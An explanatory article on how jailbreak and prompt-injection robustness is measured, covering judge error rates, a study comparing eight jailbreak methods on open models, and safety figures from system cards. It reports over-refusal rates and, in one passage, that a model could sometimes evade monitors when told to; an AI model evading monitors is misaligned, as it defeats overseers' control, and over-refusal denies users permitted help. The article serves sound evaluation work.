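The judge can create a difference between two rates even when they estimate the same quantity. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply in 50% of answers, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

This happens if the judge detects 76% of the first model's compliant answers and mistakes 16% of its refusals for compliance, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, so evaluators should report both error rates separately for each model and attack method. In practice, two judges often labelled the style of safe answer given by Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

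Readers often can't check either condition from published papers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. Without a record of every attempt, nobody can recalculate the rate on a different basis. Their criticism doesn't apply to testers who only want to find examples of failure, since one harmful answer is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

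### Eight attack methods and three judges

Researchers at the University of Oldenburg and Chalmers University of Technology measured how much these choices matter. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, they tested eight attack methods on three open models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They used the same 50 harmful requests throughout, from a public set called AdvBench, and three judges:

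- A phrase search counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases.
- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gave each answer a risk score. Scores above 0.5 counted as successes.
- Qwen3 30B followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. Refusals score 0. Other answers get ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are, which the method combines into a score from 0 to 1. An answer with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and just fails, while a 3 and a 4 are enough to pass.

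The table shows the share of requests broken, averaged over the three models. The last row gives the results for unchanged requests.

| Attack method | Phrase search | Classifier | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
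| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource language method ranks first with two of the judges and last with the third. The researchers read the final Vicuna answers that the classifier's scorer had selected and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but didn't help anyone.

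Phrase search was not always the most lenient judge, though. Qwen3 counted all 50 requests as broken by PAP on Vicuna, while phrase search counted only 46. Every answer to the other four must have contained a refusal phrase, yet Qwen3 rated at least one answer to each as helpful. The classifier and Qwen3 also disagreed in both directions. Without human labels for individual answers, the disagreements don't show which judge was wrong.

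The table is not a fair ranking of the attack methods either, because some got one answer per request, while rewriting could generate up to 25.

### Reversing a ranking by changing the tries

A follow-up test on Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, shows how much the results depend on the number of attempts each attack gets. In the main test, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single answer. The researchers then gave DeepInception five answers and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind.

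Repetition alone could explain most of the original result for rewriting. If each search had an independent 16% chance of breaking a request, five searches would break 58% of requests, close to the observed 64%. If each DeepInception try had an independent 32% chance of breaking any request, five tries would break 85%. The observed 66% is lower, as expected if some requests are much harder to break than others.

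The researchers caution that the change affected both the number of searches and the number of answers, so they can't separate the two effects. Equal numbers of answers also don't mean equal effort, because rewriting requires extra model calls to revise and check prompts. They recommend reporting results at several budgets.

### One hundred answers to an unchanged request

In the main test, Llama 2 received each unchanged request once, and none of the three judges found a success among the 50 answers. A developer who tested only the unchanged requests would have reported a perfect refusal rate.

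The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They used the same 50 requests:

| Judge | Requests broken within 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Phrase search | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50% |
| Informal inspection | about 42% |

The 42% comes from the subjective judgement of one author, who largely agreed with Qwen3 on the cases it had counted as successes. The true figure could be higher, because the classifier's scorer selected the best of the 100 answers to each request. If the other judges saw only that answer, they may have missed real help in the other 99.

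The researchers point out several limits. They tested only three small open models on 50 requests, so the results may not hold for deployed systems, other languages or other kinds of harm. They did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary, and they make no claim of statistical significance. Nobody has independently checked Qwen3's accuracy as a judge in this setting. Two of the attack methods also relied on Qwen3, PAP to reword prompts and PAIR to judge attempts during the search. A successful score doesn't show that an answer would help someone cause harm.

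In a supplementary test, three models rated the general quality of answers from 1 to 10. Adding an invented book reference lowered the average rating Qwen3 8B gave from 7.8 to 6.3, but raised Llama 2's from 7.0 to 7.1. This test used a different task and different judges, so it doesn't measure the error rates in the main test, but it is a reason to check whether features unrelated to harm affect a judge's ratings.

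### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards, often with a shorter summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give a refusal rate. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for Sol.

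The 91.5% figure is a poor guide to how refusals hold up against a persistent adversary. Ten tries at each request could break anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of them, depending on whether refusals always fail on the same requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests in more detail. The table shows what these descriptions specify.

| Test | Figure | Wordings | Tries | Judge |
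|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreaks | Share of attacks refused | Fixed prompts written by attacker models | Not specified | Not named |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Share of cases with no unsafe help in n attempts | Attackers adapt to each answer | Varied | Not named; scores depend on how useful an answer is for causing harm |
| Biology | Share of safe answers, and of harmless requests not refused | Synthetic, red-team and user prompts | Not specified | Not named |
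| SecureBio's BioTIER | Share of designated requests refused | BioTIER requests | Not specified | Several models identify refusals that are not outright blocks |

The descriptions include no judge error rates. They also omit how many of the static prompts make the same request, so a reader can't calculate a broken-request fraction from the share of attacks refused.

Static prompts also give a new model an advantage, because the attacker models wrote them to break earlier models. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that broke the first model, the first model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low refusal rates are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show whether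 Astra's training works against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't remove the advantage over the earlier models.

The multi-turn test is more informative about persistent adversaries. Its figure is the share of cases in which the model never gives unsafe help in n attempts, which is one minus ASR@n. The attackers were also quite different from those in training. Both jailbreak tests ran without the filters OpenAI uses in its products, so they measure only the model's learned refusals.

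For biology, OpenAI reports harmful and harmless requests together:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests answered safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7% for Sol to 0.2% for Astra, but over-refusal doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls the increase a slight regression, but the overview claims improvement both in handling harmful requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. Someone who read only the overview would expect over-refusal to have fallen.

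SecureBio, an outside organisation, found a similar trade-off when it tested the models with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

Astra scored 99.8% on severe requests without filters and 82.9% with safeguards, but these figures fail the first condition for a comparison. SecureBio used different requests and counted refusals, while OpenAI counted safe answers. An answer can be safe without being a refusal, for example if it gives only general information.

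Refusal rates also depend on the type of account. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a configuration for defenders, it completed 92%. A refusal rate for "Astra" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator names the configuration.

Four private organisations searched for serious jailbreaks before the release, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. This is useful evidence, but the description omits how many hours they worked, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on their chance of success. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed to the card, but its tests there concern whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

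### Keeping prompt injection separate

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for a user. The attacker is usually a third party, and the user may be the victim. The model should ignore the hidden instruction and complete the user's task, so refusing the user's request would not solve the problem.

These figures are easy to confuse with refusal rates. OpenAI reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. This rate is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested, with safeguards in place. Astra's refusal rate in the cyber jailbreak evaluations was 91.5%, which also leaves 8.5%, but the match is a coincidence.

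OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injections gives a much more favourable figure. Astra resisted 99.79% of the injections, compared with 96.23% for Sol. This is an average over single queries, so anyone who quotes it beside the result for 15 attempts should explain the difference.

### Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes in words how the model changed from Opus 5. In single-turn tests, the new model gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. It rarely refused harmless requests. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

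"Slightly" is hard to interpret here. If requests about illegal substances make up 5% of a test and their failure rate rises by 20 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only one point, but the change could matter a great deal to anyone concerned about that subject. A reader needs the results by subject and the number of requests in each.

The summary also covers tests of agentic security tasks, run without the additional safeguards used in production. Of all the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use tasks and refused malicious ones least often. This suggests that it is more willing to help in general, rather than better at telling malicious tasks from the others.

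A model's refusals are also only part of a product's protection. Anthropic says it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. The wider margin could lower the success rate of attacks on the product and raise over-refusal even if the model doesn't change.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is more open about its judges because it publishes their error rates against human labels, although these rates can't hold for the whole test. Its 18.65% for attack prompts is a share of answers, so it is comparable with other averages but not with a broken-request fraction.

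### Whether a better score means a safer system

A higher refusal rate on the same requests, under the same conditions and with the same judge, is good evidence that a model resists those attacks better. Developers need such scores to find out whether their training worked. Results against attackers not used in training, like those for Astra, support a broader claim.

Safety also depends on how much harm a failure can do. In OpenAI's cyber evaluations, the failure rate fell almost fivefold, from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. But Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cyber capability. If one failure by Astra could do more than five times as much harm as one by Sol, the expected harm would rise despite the better score. Refusal tests can't show whether this is the case because they don't measure harm.

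Other protections may also weaken while refusals improve. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. This is a different risk from users asking for harmful help, but anyone claiming that the whole system is safer would have to consider both.

### A model report

An evaluator can prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing a short report alongside each score. The report should begin with the threat model, the tested model's exact version and settings, and whether filters were on. It should then explain where the requests came from, who wrote the rewordings, and how the evaluator checked that each rewording preserves the original request.

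The table is a template, filled in for models A, B and C. "Missing" marks fields that the invented data doesn't cover. The intervals for broken requests are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Field | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Model version, settings and filters | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Source of requests and check of meaning | Missing | Missing | Missing |
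| Harmful requests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewordings per request | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers per wording | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge | Assumed perfect | Assumed perfect | Assumed perfect |
| Judge's measured error rates | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Mean refusal rate | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Clustered standard error | 0 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| Requests broken by any of 10 rewordings | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 1 of 10 (2–40%) | 2 of 10 (6–51%) |
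| Pairwise flip rate | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR@1, ASR@3 and ASR@10 | 10%, 30%, 100% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Variation between repeated answers | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| The same figures for harmless requests | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The evaluator should state how the tries in the attempt curve were drawn. Here, each try uses a different rewording, in random order. For harmless requests, the broken-request fraction becomes the share refused in at least one wording, and the evaluator should also report the share refused in every wording.

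In a paper's abstract, the result for model A could read: "We worded each of 10 harmful requests ten ways and sampled one answer per wording. Model A refused 90% of the 100 wordings, but it complied with every request in at least one wording." Without the clause after "but", readers might mistake 90% for strong protection against someone who keeps trying.

Readers can also use the report to check which differences between the models are reliable. Model C's average compliance is 10 points higher than model A's (standard error 13 points) and model B's (standard error 10 points), and the difference from model B comes from a single request. Ten requests are therefore too few to show that model C has the worst average.

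The difference in broken requests between models A and B is much clearer. Nine requests broke on model A only, and none broke on model B only. If a request that broke on just one model were equally likely to break on either, all nine would break on the same model only 0.4% of the time. For models A and C, the count is eight to none, which would happen 0.8% of the time. An evaluator can run this test only with results for each request, because the totals don't show which requests broke on both models.

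The outcome table itself is therefore worth publishing. It can list each request, wording and answer by number, along with the judge's label, and leave out the harmful text. Readers could then calculate the average, the broken-request fraction or the attempt curve themselves, and compare two models at the same number of tries even if the original papers reported results for different numbers of tries.
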